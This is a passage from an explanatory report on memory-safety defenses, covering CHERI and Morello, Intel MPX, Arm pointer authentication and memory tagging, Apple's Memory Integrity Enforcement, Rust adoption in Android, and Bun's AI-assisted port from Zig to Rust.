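The largest porting study took place in 2021, before Morello was available. Three of CHERI's developers adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software in three staff-months, according to Watson, Chisnall and colleagues. The developers changed roughly 1,600 lines, or 0.026%. The kernel of FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, needed changes to a larger share of its lines, 1.4%, because a kernel manages memory directly.

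Old code often causes trouble by storing a pointer in an ordinary integer:

```c
long saved = (long) p;       /* keeps only the address */
char *q = (char *) saved;    /* q has no tag */
```

This works on a conventional processor if `long` is large enough for an address. On CHERI, `saved` has no room for the bounds or the tag, so the program fails when it uses `q`. Replacing `long` with `intptr_t`, an integer type that C provides for holding pointers, fixes the problem.

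By 2024 about 10,000 software packages had memory-safe versions for Morello, compared with 24,000 ordinary packages. Some of the memory-safe versions passed extensive tests, while others were known to compile "but little more." The main gaps were the Firefox and Chromium browsers and the systems that run Java and JavaScript, which generate machine code and depend heavily on the layout of pointers.

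CHERI comes close to source compatibility, unlike Cyclone and CCured. But like fat pointers, it changes the layout of any structure that contains a pointer, so developers have to recompile a program together with its libraries. Morello can run old programs unchanged, but without CHERI's protection.

The expected benefit is large. Microsoft studied its own past vulnerabilities and estimated that CHERI would have stopped at least 67% of them. CHERI's developers estimated 74% in a study of desktop software. Both studies count a crash as a success if it prevents the attacker from doing anything worse.

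### Morello's slowdown and the cost of wider pointers

Arm had only a year to design Morello, so it kept most of the Neoverse N1 unchanged. In *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023) tried to separate CHERI's own overhead from the effects of the short schedule. They corrected Morello's known weaknesses one at a time on an FPGA version and repeated a standard set of processor tests. The table also includes a starting figure from CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results*, the project's online account of the same work.

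| Version | Average overhead |
|---|---|
| Morello as built, with ordinary memory-safe code | 28.0% |
| Code that avoids a weakness in how Morello predicts jumps | 15.0% |
| Also without a slow error check that newer Arm processors could avoid | 7.4% |
| Also with more space for writes waiting to reach memory | 5.7% |
| Estimate for a mature processor | 1.8 to 3.0% |

Watson and colleagues estimated the last row by running ordinary programs compiled with pointers padded to 128 bits, not CHERI code. They regarded larger pointers, which fill the processor's caches sooner, as CHERI's one essential overhead. If the estimate is right, about nine tenths of the original slowdown came from the prototype and its software. CHERI's additions also increased the area of the processor cores and their caches by less than 6%.

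The estimate comes from people at Cambridge, Arm and Google who helped develop CHERI, and nobody has built the processor it describes. The estimate also leaves out the searches for pointers to freed memory. Other tests on Morello gave much worse results. In *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023), a Python interpreter took 1.4 to 2 times as long to run even after tuning, although much of the slowdown seemed to come from an inefficient compiler. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023), which compared memory managers on the board, found that the differences between ordinary and memory-safe builds were far larger than expected.

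CHERI's slowdown depends on how many pointers a program handles. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) found that on Morello, the same cache space held only half as many entries from a list of pointers, while copying plain data was no slower. For most programs, a good CHERI processor could plausibly keep the slowdown below the 10% that industry usually tolerates, but a Python server or a database index might exceed it.

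### Why hardware makers, software makers and buyers all wait

DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study by the consultancy RSM for the UK's technology ministry, blamed a deadlock among three groups:

- Hardware makers won't produce a processor that has no software, because nobody would buy it.
- Software makers won't write code for a processor that doesn't exist.
- Buyers don't ask for safer hardware, because they are largely unaware of the risk.

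Phones show how strong these obstacles are. Digital Security by Design had considered them the most valuable market, since support from two of the three main operating systems would bring CHERI to about 60% of it. But a new processor of this class takes 200 to 300 engineer-years, and CHERI's circuits would take space from features that customers do request, such as better cameras and battery life. The maker of the operating system would also have to keep every program in its app store working. Google, Apple and Microsoft all knew about CHERI, but none of them had ordered it. Arm already offered memory tagging, a weaker but cheaper hardware defense.

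RSM's interviews led to this ranking.

| Sector | Prospects in 2024 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded and internet-connected devices | Most likely, perhaps within 2 to 3 years | Simple, cheap processors; sometimes only thousands of lines of code to recompile |
| Defense | Possible, but at least 5 years away | Government can require it; orders are small |
| Cars | Possible, but slow | Strong safety case; long development times and many suppliers |
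| Telecoms infrastructure | Possible, but slow | Expensive equipment worth protecting; low profit margins and slow replacement |
| Phones | Least likely | Costly processors and a vast amount of existing software |

The UK government had paid for both CHERI's development and this study, and many of the people interviewed belonged to the program. These ties could have biased the study toward optimism, so the doubts it reports about phones, the program's main target, are more convincing than the hopes it reports for other sectors.

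Public money partly broke the deadlock, because once Morello existed, companies and universities adapted more than 100 million lines of code to CHERI. But the boards cost about $10,000 each and were only for experiments, so they couldn't create a market. DSIT noted that the people who suffer from a security breach are usually not those who choose a product's security features.

### RISC-V designs and the first CHERIoT chips

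The embedded market needed a much smaller processor than Morello. Microsoft's CHERIoT is based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without a license fee. Amar, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CHERIoT*, argued that small devices have little room on the chip for security features, yet often run code written in unsafe languages and increasingly connect to the internet. Their developers are also used to recompiling everything for a new chip. In a talk published by InfoQ, one of CHERIoT's designers said these developers wouldn't mind being asked to recompile, but would end the conversation if asked to rewrite 20 years of C code.

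Microsoft published its CHERIoT processor design in February 2023, according to Watson (2024). That October, the European company Codasip announced a commercial CHERI design, also based on RISC-V. DSIT considered this significant because Codasip had acted for commercial reasons, without money from the UK program. SCI Semiconductor aimed to have the first CHERIoT chip in 2024 but didn't announce it until March 2026. The chip, called ICENI, runs at up to 250 MHz and includes protection against use-after-free errors. A co-founder of the company wrote the announcement on the CHERIoT project's website and disclosed the connection.

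*SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, September 2026) reported that SCI Semiconductor had more than £2 million in orders and £7.7 million in government contracts. The company called demand "overwhelming," but by its own figures most of the money still came from governments.

The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that use of CHERI was growing but remained concentrated in evaluations, prototypes and early pilots. Software was maturing quickly, but most organizations still depended on FPGAs, development boards or early chips. Barriers included limited chip production, a shortage of skills, unfinished standards and weak commercial demand. The CHERI Alliance exists to promote the technology, and DSIT funded the work, according to Finney's *CHERI Adoption Programme* (2026). An organization with these interests is unlikely to understate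 adoption, so the finding that CHERI is still at the pilot stage is credible.

The CHERI Research Centre, which opened at Cambridge in 2025 with government support, is addressing the remaining obstacles in two ways. It is helping to add CHERI to the RISC-V standard, so that the same software can run on chips from different makers. It is also working on standard definitions of memory safety, which would let buyers and regulators ask for memory safety in a contract. The UK announced another £21 million for CHERI in November 2025.

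AI may change how useful CHERI is. Rebert considered what would happen if AI could or couldn't translate most existing C and C++ code into safer languages. If it can't, CHERI could protect old code that a company depends on but can't change. If it can, CHERI would be needed only for code that safe languages don't fully cover, such as operating systems that control hardware directly, programs that generate machine code, and the C and C++ that would remain after a large rewrite.

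## Intel MPX, Arm pointer authentication and memory tagging, 2013 to 2026

While CHERI was still experimental, large chip makers put three smaller defenses into ordinary processors. Intel announced MPX (Memory Protection Extensions) in 2013 and began selling it in 2015, but had dropped it by 2020. Arm designed pointer authentication and memory tagging, and Apple now uses both by default in its own software. All three had hardware support, so something else must explain why Intel dropped MPX while Apple adopted the other two.

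### How MPX stored bounds

Intel designed MPX to speed up bounds checks of the kind SoftBound makes in software. Researchers at Rutgers pointed out that MPX closely matched SoftBound and that Intel's specification did not seem to address use-after-free errors.

A processor with MPX has four extra registers, and each holds the lowest and highest valid address for one pointer. For the 50-byte `buffer` at address 4096, these are 4096 and 4145. Before the program uses the pointer, one new instruction checks that it is not below the lowest address, and another checks that it is not above the highest.

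Four registers are too few for a real program, so most bounds have to go into memory. When the program stores a pointer, it also writes an entry in a separate bounds table. The entry takes up 32 bytes, four times as much as the pointer, and contains the two bounds and a copy of the pointer. The copy allows protected code to work with old libraries:

1. The program stores a pointer to address 4096, and the table entry records 4096 and the bounds.
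2. An old library changes the pointer to 8192 but leaves the table alone.
3. The program loads the pointer and its bounds. Because 8192 doesn't match the copy, the processor lets this pointer access any address.

SoftBound would stop the program here with a false alarm, whereas MPX lets it continue but leaves this pointer unprotected. According to GCC's documentation, MPX can still raise a false alarm in rare cases. For example, if the library replaces the object with a larger one at the same address, the copy still matches but the bounds are out of date.

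### Tests of MPX on 38 programs

Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues (2018), in *Intel MPX Explained*, ran 38 benchmark programs with MPX, using both GCC and Intel's own compiler.

| What MPX checked | Average overhead, GCC | Average overhead, Intel compiler | Programs broken, GCC | Programs broken, Intel compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only, with one set of bounds per object | 29% | 18% | 3 | 5 |
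| Reads and writes, with one set of bounds per object | 139% | 46% | 2 | 8 |
| Reads and writes, with separate bounds for an object's fields (the default) | 152% | 47% | 4 | 9 |
| The same, but keeping bounds when pointers pass to or from unprotected libraries | Not given | Not given | 34 | 29 |

AddressSanitizer, which needs no special hardware, had an overhead of 55% in the same tests and broke none of the programs. But MPX ran far more programs than SoftBound, which ran only 7 of the 31 larger ones.

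MPX was slow for two main reasons. The processor could do many of its bounds checks on only one of its internal units, so they had to run one after another. Loading bounds from the table also took two extra memory reads and several other steps. A small test program that did little except store pointers took five times as long to run. Processors without MPX skipped the new instructions, but skipping them still slowed programs from Intel's compiler by 15% and those from GCC by 60 to 90%. A company that shipped one protected version to everyone would have slowed its customers' older machines without protecting them.

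Some programs broke because of compiler bugs, and others because they used C in ways that MPX did not allow for. For example, programmers often end a structure with a one-element array and then reserve extra memory for more elements. MPX gives the array bounds for one element, so accessing the second element causes a false alarm. Seven programs did this, but small changes fixed them all, and the table doesn't count them as broken. Programs that managed memory in their own way were harder to fix.

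MPX was also unreliable in programs with several threads, which run at the same time and share memory. A thread loads a pointer and then its bounds in two separate steps. If another thread replaces both with those of object B between these steps, the first thread can end up with a pointer to object A and the bounds of B. A valid access to A then causes a false alarm, and an overflow from A into B passes the check. Oleksenko and colleagues produced both errors in a small test. The C standard has ruled out this kind of unsynchronized sharing since 2011, but older programs may still do it.

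GCC's default settings gave weak protection as well. Of 64 artificial attacks that worked on unprotected programs, 41 still worked with MPX, partly because a faulty version of the copying function `memcpy` discarded the bounds. Stricter settings stopped all 64, but they included the one in the last row of the table, which broke 34 of the 38 programs.

The effect on servers varied. Apache lost less than 5% of its throughput because the network was the bottleneck, but its memory use rose from 9.4 MB to 120 MB. Memcached, which keeps frequently requested data in memory, lost about half its throughput.

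### The removal of MPX from GCC and Linux

GCC's developers removed MPX support before releasing version 9.1 in May 2019. In January 2020, Intel engineer Dave Hansen (2020) proposed deleting most of the remaining MPX code from the Linux kernel because GCC no longer supported it. Larabel (2020), in *Gutting Out Intel MPX Support To Be Finished Up In The Linux 5.6 Kernel*, added that few developers had used MPX and that more used AddressSanitizer and similar tools. Intel also decided to leave MPX out of future processors, according to the website for *Intel MPX Explained*.

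MPX depended on GCC and Linux, which Intel did not control. But Oleksenko and colleagues concluded that fixing most of its speed and usability problems would have required substantial changes to the design. MPX would probably have failed even if GCC's developers had supported it for longer.

### Signed pointers

Pointer authentication does not check bounds, so it can't prevent an overflow. It makes most altered code addresses useless instead. A 64-bit pointer has unused bits at the top, and the processor puts a short signature there. Apple's *Operating system integrity* explains which values go into each signature. For the return address of `greet`, the process is as follows:

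1. When `greet` begins, the processor calculates a signature from the return address, a secret key and the location where the program stores the address.
2. Before `greet` returns, the processor checks the signature.
3. If the signature is correct, the processor restores the unused bits and jumps to the address. Otherwise it ends the program.

An attacker can still overwrite the return address but can't calculate a valid signature without the key. Copying a signed return address from elsewhere on the stack also fails, because the signature depends on where the address is stored.

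Apple leaves the location out when it signs ordinary function pointers. In the earlier `sort` example, an attacker who found a signed pointer to `run_command` could therefore copy it into `cmp`, and the check would pass. Apple protects C++ function tables better by including both the location and a value calculated from the function's name.

Signing and checking pointers takes a few extra instructions, but the pointers stay the same size and need no table. Apple introduced pointer authentication in 2018 with the A12 processor. Its description doesn't give the overhead, but Apple evidently finds the slowdown acceptable, since it uses the feature throughout its system software and built-in apps. Others followed, including Fedora, which began compiling its Arm packages with signed return addresses in 2020.

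### Tags on 16-byte units

Arm published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. It gives each 16-byte unit of memory a 4-bit tag, which has 16 possible values. Each pointer also has a tag in its unused bits, and the processor compares the two tags on every access.

Suppose a program allocates the 50-byte `buffer` on the heap at address 4096. The memory manager rounds the size up to 64 bytes, or four units, and picks tag 5 at random. The next object starts at 4160 and has tag 9.

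| Access through the pointer to `buffer` | Tag of the memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Byte 49, at address 4145 | 5 | Allowed, correctly |
| Byte 50, at address 4146 | 5 | Allowed, but reaches only padding |
| Byte 64, at address 4160 | 9 | Detected |
| Byte 10, after the program has freed `buffer` and the block has the new tag 12 | 12 | Detected |

If the second object's tag is random, it has a 1 in 16 chance of also being 5, in which case the wrong access goes undetected. An attack that needs two wrong accesses, to objects with independent tags, escapes detection 1 time in 256. A memory manager can catch more simple overflows by always giving neighboring blocks different tags.

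As with ASLR, an attacker can keep guessing if a server restarts after each crash. If the server picks new tags each time, the attacker has a better than even chance of guessing correctly within 11 attempts. But the failed attempts crash the program, and the crash reports can lead developers to the flaw.

*ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that unreliable exploits are worth far less to attackers for this reason. The paper also notes that tagging doesn't detect overflows inside an object, and that an attacker who learns a tag may be able to forge a pointer that passes the check.

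### Immediate and delayed checks

A processor can check tags in two ways. In synchronous mode it stops the program at the faulty instruction, before the access takes effect. In asynchronous mode it lets the program continue and only records that an error occurred. The kernel reads this record when the program next calls it, for example to send data over the network.

Asynchronous checking is usually faster because the processor doesn't wait for each result. But an attacker has a short time to act before the kernel detects the error, and developers don't find out which instruction caused it.

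Noh and colleagues measured both modes with standard sets of test programs from 2006 and 2017.

| Processor core | Test set | Average overhead, asynchronous | Average overhead, synchronous | Highest overhead, synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 8, fastest core | 2006 | 8% | 56% | 564% |
| Google Pixel 8, middle core | 2006 | 18% | 23% | 83% |
| Google Pixel 8, low-power core | 2006 | 8% | 14% | 32% |
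| AmpereOne server processor | 2006 | Not supported | 10% | 43% |
| AmpereOne server processor | 2017 | Not supported | 3% | 25% |
| Apple M5 | 2017 | Not supported | 2% | 29% |

The Pixel and Apple figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. AmpereOne's overhead was about three times as high on the 2006 set as on the 2017 set.

The 564% came from a design choice in the Pixel's fastest core, which doesn't start a write to tagged memory until it has checked the tag for the previous write. The middle core didn't have this problem, so tagging doesn't inherently require this delay. Ampere confirmed that a flaw in its processor had caused the 43% and told the researchers that its next generation would fix it.

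The highest overheads in the 2017 set came from a program that allocates large blocks of memory, which take time to tag. When Noh and colleagues tagged only blocks smaller than 32 KB, Apple's figure fell from 29% to 8%. Their M5 results are preliminary, and they used a different memory manager from Apple's.

Tests on server software gave similar results. Memory tagging at first slowed Memcached by up to 40% on AmpereOne, mostly because the Linux kernel's settings caused unnecessary tag checks. Correcting those settings reduced the overhead to about 5%. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) also reports overheads in the middle single digits. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* found that tagging had little effect on database reads but slowed writes more.

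Each 16 bytes of memory also needs a four-bit tag, so Arm's standard design sets aside about 3% of memory in advance. Ampere avoids this by storing tags in space that normally holds error-correction data.

### From an Android option to Apple's default

Google's Pixel phones supported tagging before Apple's did, but Google left it optional and offered it to people who joined its program for users at high risk of attack. GrapheneOS, a security-focused Android-based system for Pixel phones, also used tagging before Apple (The Eclectic Light Company, *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?*, 2025).

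In September 2025 Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which is always on in every iPhone 17 model and the iPhone Air. It covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes three parts:

- The memory managers keep different types of objects on separate pages, a form of the heap partitioning that Erlingsson recommends.
- Tags protect small objects of the same type from each other. Apple uses only synchronous checking, because delayed checks would give attackers time to act.
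- Further measures keep the tags secret. Researchers had shown that attackers could learn tags on Pixel phones by exploiting work that the processor does in advance, so Apple designed its chips to keep tags from affecting that work.

Apple had also found a gap in Arm's original design, which did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Apple worked with Arm on an enhanced version, published in 2022, that makes it much harder for an overflow from a tagged object to reach untagged memory.

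Apple developed MIE over five years. Its own team of attackers tested the design throughout, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. Apple says it devoted more chip area, processor speed and memory to security than ever before, but gives no amounts. The security company Calif guessed that the work probably cost billions of dollars.

The same team tried to rebuild earlier iPhone attacks, most of them from commercial spyware, to work against MIE, but could not complete any of them. This is strong evidence that MIE stops the old attacks but weaker evidence that it stops new ones, and Apple was testing its own product. In May 2026 Calif reported the first public kernel exploit to work on a Mac with MIE, which it had developed in about a week with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The exploit altered data rather than code addresses. Calif wrote in *Apple MIE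 exploitation challenge* that Apple had fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6.

### Google, Ampere and Apple compared

MPX had high overhead, broke programs and depended on other organizations, so we can't tell from its failure which problem mattered most. Memory tagging allows a better comparison, because Google, Ampere and Apple all based their products on Arm's specification.

All three had the advantage of compatibility. Tagging requires changes to the operating system and the memory manager, but most programs can stay as they are. Apple's video for developers covers the exceptions, such as programs that compare or calculate with pointer values, which may go wrong because the tag is now part of the value. Apple lets other companies choose whether to turn on tagging in their apps, so it has not imposed this risk on them.

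Tagging's overhead was nearly as low on Ampere's processors as on Apple's, but Ampere makes only the processor. Server operators have to enable tagging in the hardware, and someone then has to turn it on for each program. Google controls Android and sells the Pixel, but it used Arm's standard processor cores, on which synchronous checking was slow. Only Apple, which had low overhead and controlled the chip, the operating system and the compiler, made tagging a default for its main products.

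Apple's control also helped it achieve the low overhead. Its engineers knew which objects the operating system would tag, so they could estimate how many checks to expect and design the chip to handle them. This makes it hard to say how much control mattered apart from its effect on speed. GrapheneOS is a partial counterexample, since it used tagging on Pixel phones without designing the chip. But its users had chosen a system that puts security first, as OpenBSD's users had.

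Intel and AMD are planning memory tagging for their own processors under the name ChkTag. Evangelista writes in *ChkTag* that it will detect both overflows and use-after-free and let developers control which instructions to check. The two companies are writing one specification with software partners, which should avoid some of the problems MPX had because only Intel's processors supported it. According to Phoronix, Intel began preparing Linux for ChkTag in 2026. Even if the overhead is low, Intel and AMD will depend on the makers of operating systems and compilers to turn it on.

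## Memory-safe languages and hardened C++ in production, 2015 to 2026

Canaries, CFI, CHERI and memory tagging are all ways to protect programs that are still written in C or C++. The alternative is to write programs in a language that rules out memory errors. Such languages were widely available by the 1990s. Java, for instance, checks every array access and never frees an object that the program can still reach. Yet in 2015 the major operating system kernels and browser engines were still almost entirely C or C++.

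### Four objections to safe languages

Java, C# and Go manage memory with a garbage collector, which searches for objects the program can no longer reach and frees them. Developers of kernels and browsers had four objections:

- A collector may pause the program while it searches. This does little harm in an accounting program, but it can make a video stutter or cause a driver to miss data from a device.
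- Safe languages ran more slowly and used more memory, partly because a collector needs plenty of spare memory to work efficiently.
- A kernel has to write to particular hardware addresses and control exactly how its data is laid out, which safe languages deliberately prevent.
- Companies already had billions of lines of working C and C++.

Garbage-collection pauses became less of a problem over time. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala, 2026) explains that Go's collector does much of its work while the program keeps running. But kernels still could not accommodate a collector. Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015, manages memory without one. Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, began it as a personal project, which Mozilla then sponsored. The same paper cites comparisons in which Rust runs about as fast as C and C++.

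Rust therefore addressed the first three objections. It did nothing about the billions of lines of existing code, most of which Google eventually chose to leave in place.

### Ownership and borrowing

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of use, the program frees the value. The owner can also hand the value to another variable or function, and then can't use it anymore. Here is a Rust version of the earlier function `report`, which printed a name after freeing it:

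```rust
fn report(name: String, closed: bool) {
    if closed {
        drop(name);            // takes ownership and frees the text
    }
    println!("{}", name);      // the compiler rejects this line
}
```

If `closed` is true, `name` no longer owns anything, so the compiler rejects the program. It would also reject `report_open`, which is harmless because it prints the name only if `closed` is false. A static analyzer that flagged harmless code like this would lose its users' trust. In Rust, the error appears while the programmer is writing the function, and moving the print statement into an `else` branch fixes it in a few seconds. Applying the same rule to millions of lines of old C would produce a huge number of warnings about working code.

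Code can also borrow a value without taking ownership. At any moment a value may have many readers or a single writer, but not both:

```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20];
let first = &scores[0];        // borrows from scores
scores.push(30);               // the compiler rejects this line
println!("{}", first);
```

The list has room for two numbers, so adding a third moves it to a larger block and frees the old one. In C++ the equivalent program would compile, and `first` would point to freed memory. Rust's compiler detects that `first` is still in use and rejects the change. These checks happen before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. Array positions are often unknown until the program is running, so Rust checks them against the array's bounds then and stops the program if one is invalid.

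The ideas behind Rust are much older than the language. Researchers had already studied type systems in which a program can use a value at most once, or in which one object owns another. Cyclone recorded the region of memory a pointer referred to in the pointer's type, so that the pointer could not outlive the region. Rust's documentation lists Cyclone among the language's influences. Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, mentions giving a retrospective talk on Rust's links to an academic workshop on ownership. Cyclone's users had to annotate old C programs. Rust's users were mostly writing new code, and its compiler infers most of what those annotations recorded.

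### Unsafe blocks

Some necessary operations can't pass these checks, such as writing to a hardware register. A programmer can put them in a block marked `unsafe`, which permits five extra actions, according to the security company OpenZeppelin:

- reading or writing through a raw pointer, which works like a pointer in C
- calling a function marked as unsafe
- using a global variable that can change
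- implementing an unsafe trait, which is a promise about a type that the compiler can't verify
- reading a union, which stores different types of data in the same place

Rust's other checks still apply inside an `unsafe` block. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* reports that most uses of `unsafe` are calls to code in other languages, such as C. Programmers are supposed to wrap unsafe code in a safe function that no caller can misuse. If they get the wrapper wrong, code with no `unsafe` in it can corrupt memory.

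### Android's new code

Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages, including Java, Kotlin and Rust. Google introduced Rust for low-level code that would otherwise have been written in C or C++. Google (2022) reported that Rust made up 21% of new low-level code in Android 13. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that by 2025 Google's own developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the system, after subtracting deleted lines.

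Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024), and fell below 20% in 2025. Counts are a better measure of progress, because a share can also fall when other flaws become more common. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory errors for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024, and Google projected 36 for the whole of 2024. If Google's projection is right, the number of memory errors fell by more than 80%, while other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114, which accounts for part of the fall in the share.

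As well as adopting new languages, Google was hardening its old C and C++ code, and it acknowledged that this hardening may be why the decline was steeper than its simulation had predicted.

Vander Stoep's comparison of the code itself is more direct. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust figure rests on a single bug, and people have had less time to find flaws in newer code. But even ten such flaws would mean a density of 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than for C and C++.

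That one bug was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, and Google fixed it before release. An attacker could not have exploited the overflow, because Android's memory allocator places inaccessible pages around large allocations. Google therefore kept its mitigations. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and the low number of bugs suggests that even this code has fewer flaws per line than C.

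Rust also saved Google's developers work. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in code review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep compared similar groups of developers, but they weren't randomly assigned, and C++ changes may more often touch old, tangled code. Still, Rust gave developers a reason to want it besides security, which canaries and CFI checks did not.

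### Why old code grows safer

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, but the number of flaws fell anyway because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Google bases this explanation on *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a 2022 study of open-source projects by Alexopoulos and colleagues. The study found that vulnerability lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, so if the average lifetime is λ years, the share of flaws that remain after t years is `e^(−t/λ)`.

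Google's simulation used an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years. After five years, `e^(−2)`, or 14%, of the original flaws remain, so the code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than when it was new. With the longer lifetimes from the open-source study, the factor is 3.4.

Suppose new C++ code adds 100 memory errors to a product each year, and developers find and fix a third of all existing ones each year. The total settles at 300, where developers fix as many errors as new code adds. If all new code is then written in Rust and adds almost no memory errors, about 200 remain after one year and about 40 after five, without anyone rewriting the old code in Rust.

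Google simulated a more gradual switch to memory-safe languages, over ten years, in a code base that doubled every six years. In the simulation, memory errors declined even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

One weakness of the argument is that researchers can measure the lifetimes only of flaws that someone has found. Code gets safer because people search it and fix what they find, and Android gets far more of this attention than most software. De Wachter and colleagues still found many memory errors in projects that had seen little fuzzing, so age alone had not made those projects safe. AI bug finders could make flaws decline faster in code that maintainers keep repairing, but make neglected old code more dangerous.

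### Partial protection for existing C and C++

Three newer measures protect old code without a rewrite. The least demanding is a hardened C++ standard library. C++ programs often keep data in containers such as `std::vector`, which already store their own length. When a program accesses element 50 of a vector, a hardened library checks that the vector has more than 50 elements and stops the program if it doesn't. An ordinary library skips this check. Google reported that these checks slowed programs by about 0.3% on average.

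Baggy Bounds slowed programs by 60% because it had to look up the size of whatever object a pointer referred to. The hardened C++ library is faster because it can get the length directly from the container, and the compiler can often prove that a check is unnecessary. But the library can't check ordinary pointers or C arrays, and it misses most use-after-free errors.

Apple's `-fbounds-safety`, a compiler option for C, covers ordinary pointers. The programmer tells the compiler where to find a pointer's length:

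```c
struct message {
    char *__counted_by(length) text;
    int length;
};
```

The compiler then checks each access to `text` against `length`. Unlike in the earlier fat-pointer example, the structure's layout stays the same, so an old library still reads the length from bytes 4 to 7. The compiler uses fat pointers only for local variables, which other libraries never access. Programmers still have to add annotations, the obstacle that stopped Cyclone, but they can do so one file at a time. Microsoft's Checked C, introduced in 2015, takes a similar approach. Neither prevents use-after-free errors.

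Fil-C is a compiler for C and C++ that stops a program when it accesses memory outside an object or after the object's release. It does this by keeping a hidden capability for each pointer and adding a garbage collector. Most programs need few or no changes, but they can't use libraries compiled without Fil-C. They also use 1 to 4 times as many processor cycles and 3 to 6 times as much memory, according to two outside estimates that Rebert quotes.

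SoftBound with CETS offered roughly this trade-off in 2010, and *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) explains who might now accept it. Many everyday programs could run several times slower without anyone noticing. Rust is often a good fit for programs that can't tolerate a garbage collector or incompatible libraries. Fil-C also leaves the bugs in place and turns them into crashes, which an attacker can sometimes use to take a service offline.

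Combining several partial measures may slow programs more than using a safe language would. Laramore and colleagues paired Checked C with memory managers that prevent use-after-free, and compared the result with Rust on nine small benchmark tasks. Rust was faster on seven, and the protected C programs took up to 4.5 times as long. Combining Checked C with a tag-based relative of AddressSanitizer caused an immediate crash. These tests did not measure the effort of rewriting a large program, which was the main reason to keep C.

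### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, AI made rewriting a large program in a memory-safe language look like much less work. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a newer language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, moved it to Rust in 11 days using Anthropic's Claude. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

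Bun's developers already ran their tests with AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed the program around the clock. They kept finding use-after-free errors, many of them where memory that Bun managed by hand met memory that the JavaScript engine collected automatically. Sumner estimated that a manual rewrite would take a small team a year, during which users would get no improvements. He had Claude do it in stages:

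1. Claude and Sumner wrote a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust.
2. Claude traced how long each field of each data structure had to live, because Rust needs to know this and Zig doesn't record it.
3. One copy of Claude translated a file. Two others, which saw only the new code and not the translator's reasoning, looked for errors, and another applied the corrections.
4. After a trial on 3 files, up to 64 copies worked through all 1,448.
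5. Claude fixed the compiler's errors and then worked until Bun's existing tests passed.

The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the port. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the port since June 17. Willison (2026) wrote that hardly anyone noticed the change, and put the cost of the AI work at about $165,000.

Bun's price was about 31 cents per line. The industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines is $1,000 per line, about 3,000 times as much. The comparison favors AI because it leaves out Sumner's time and everything after the 11 days, and because few old C programs have tests with a million checks. But even 100 times Bun's price would be about $31 per line, far below the industry estimate.

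Rebert's slides give 2060 as a possible date for completing the move to memory safety, or 2035 if AI makes software development 10 to 100 times faster. Both dates have question marks, and the slides show no calculation. Cutting a year's work to 11 days is a 33-fold speedup, within Rebert's range, but it applies to only one part of the job. Rebert also lists the chain of outside libraries that companies depend on as an unsolved problem, and many of those libraries have no developer like Sumner to supervise a port.

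### Errors that survive translation

Code that compiles as Rust can still have memory errors if it uses `unsafe`. According to the Russian-language news report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), about 4% of Bun's new code was in unsafe blocks, about the same share as in Android. Sumner had chosen to make the Rust code closely imitate the Zig code first and clean it up later. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 uses of `unsafe` and classed many of them as replaceable.

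One bug that Claude's reviewers caught shows how such errors arise. A function in Bun called a C library to close a connection, which the library does a moment later. Rust freed the connection's memory as soon as the function ended, so the library was left with a dangling pointer and would have freed the memory a second time. The code compiled because the compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer. The reviewers missed another bug, which Random Chaos, a technology news site, described as a faulty wrapper in Bun that let ordinary safe code cause a memory error.

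A translation can also change what the program does. Bun's developers found 19 regressions, which they say they have fixed. Between July 7 and mid-August, Sumner announced and missed release dates for the first stable version, according to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Kelley (2026) argued in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Bun's main problem had been the quality of its code. Kelley created Zig, so he has a stake in the dispute. If he is right, a close translation will have kept some of the poor design.

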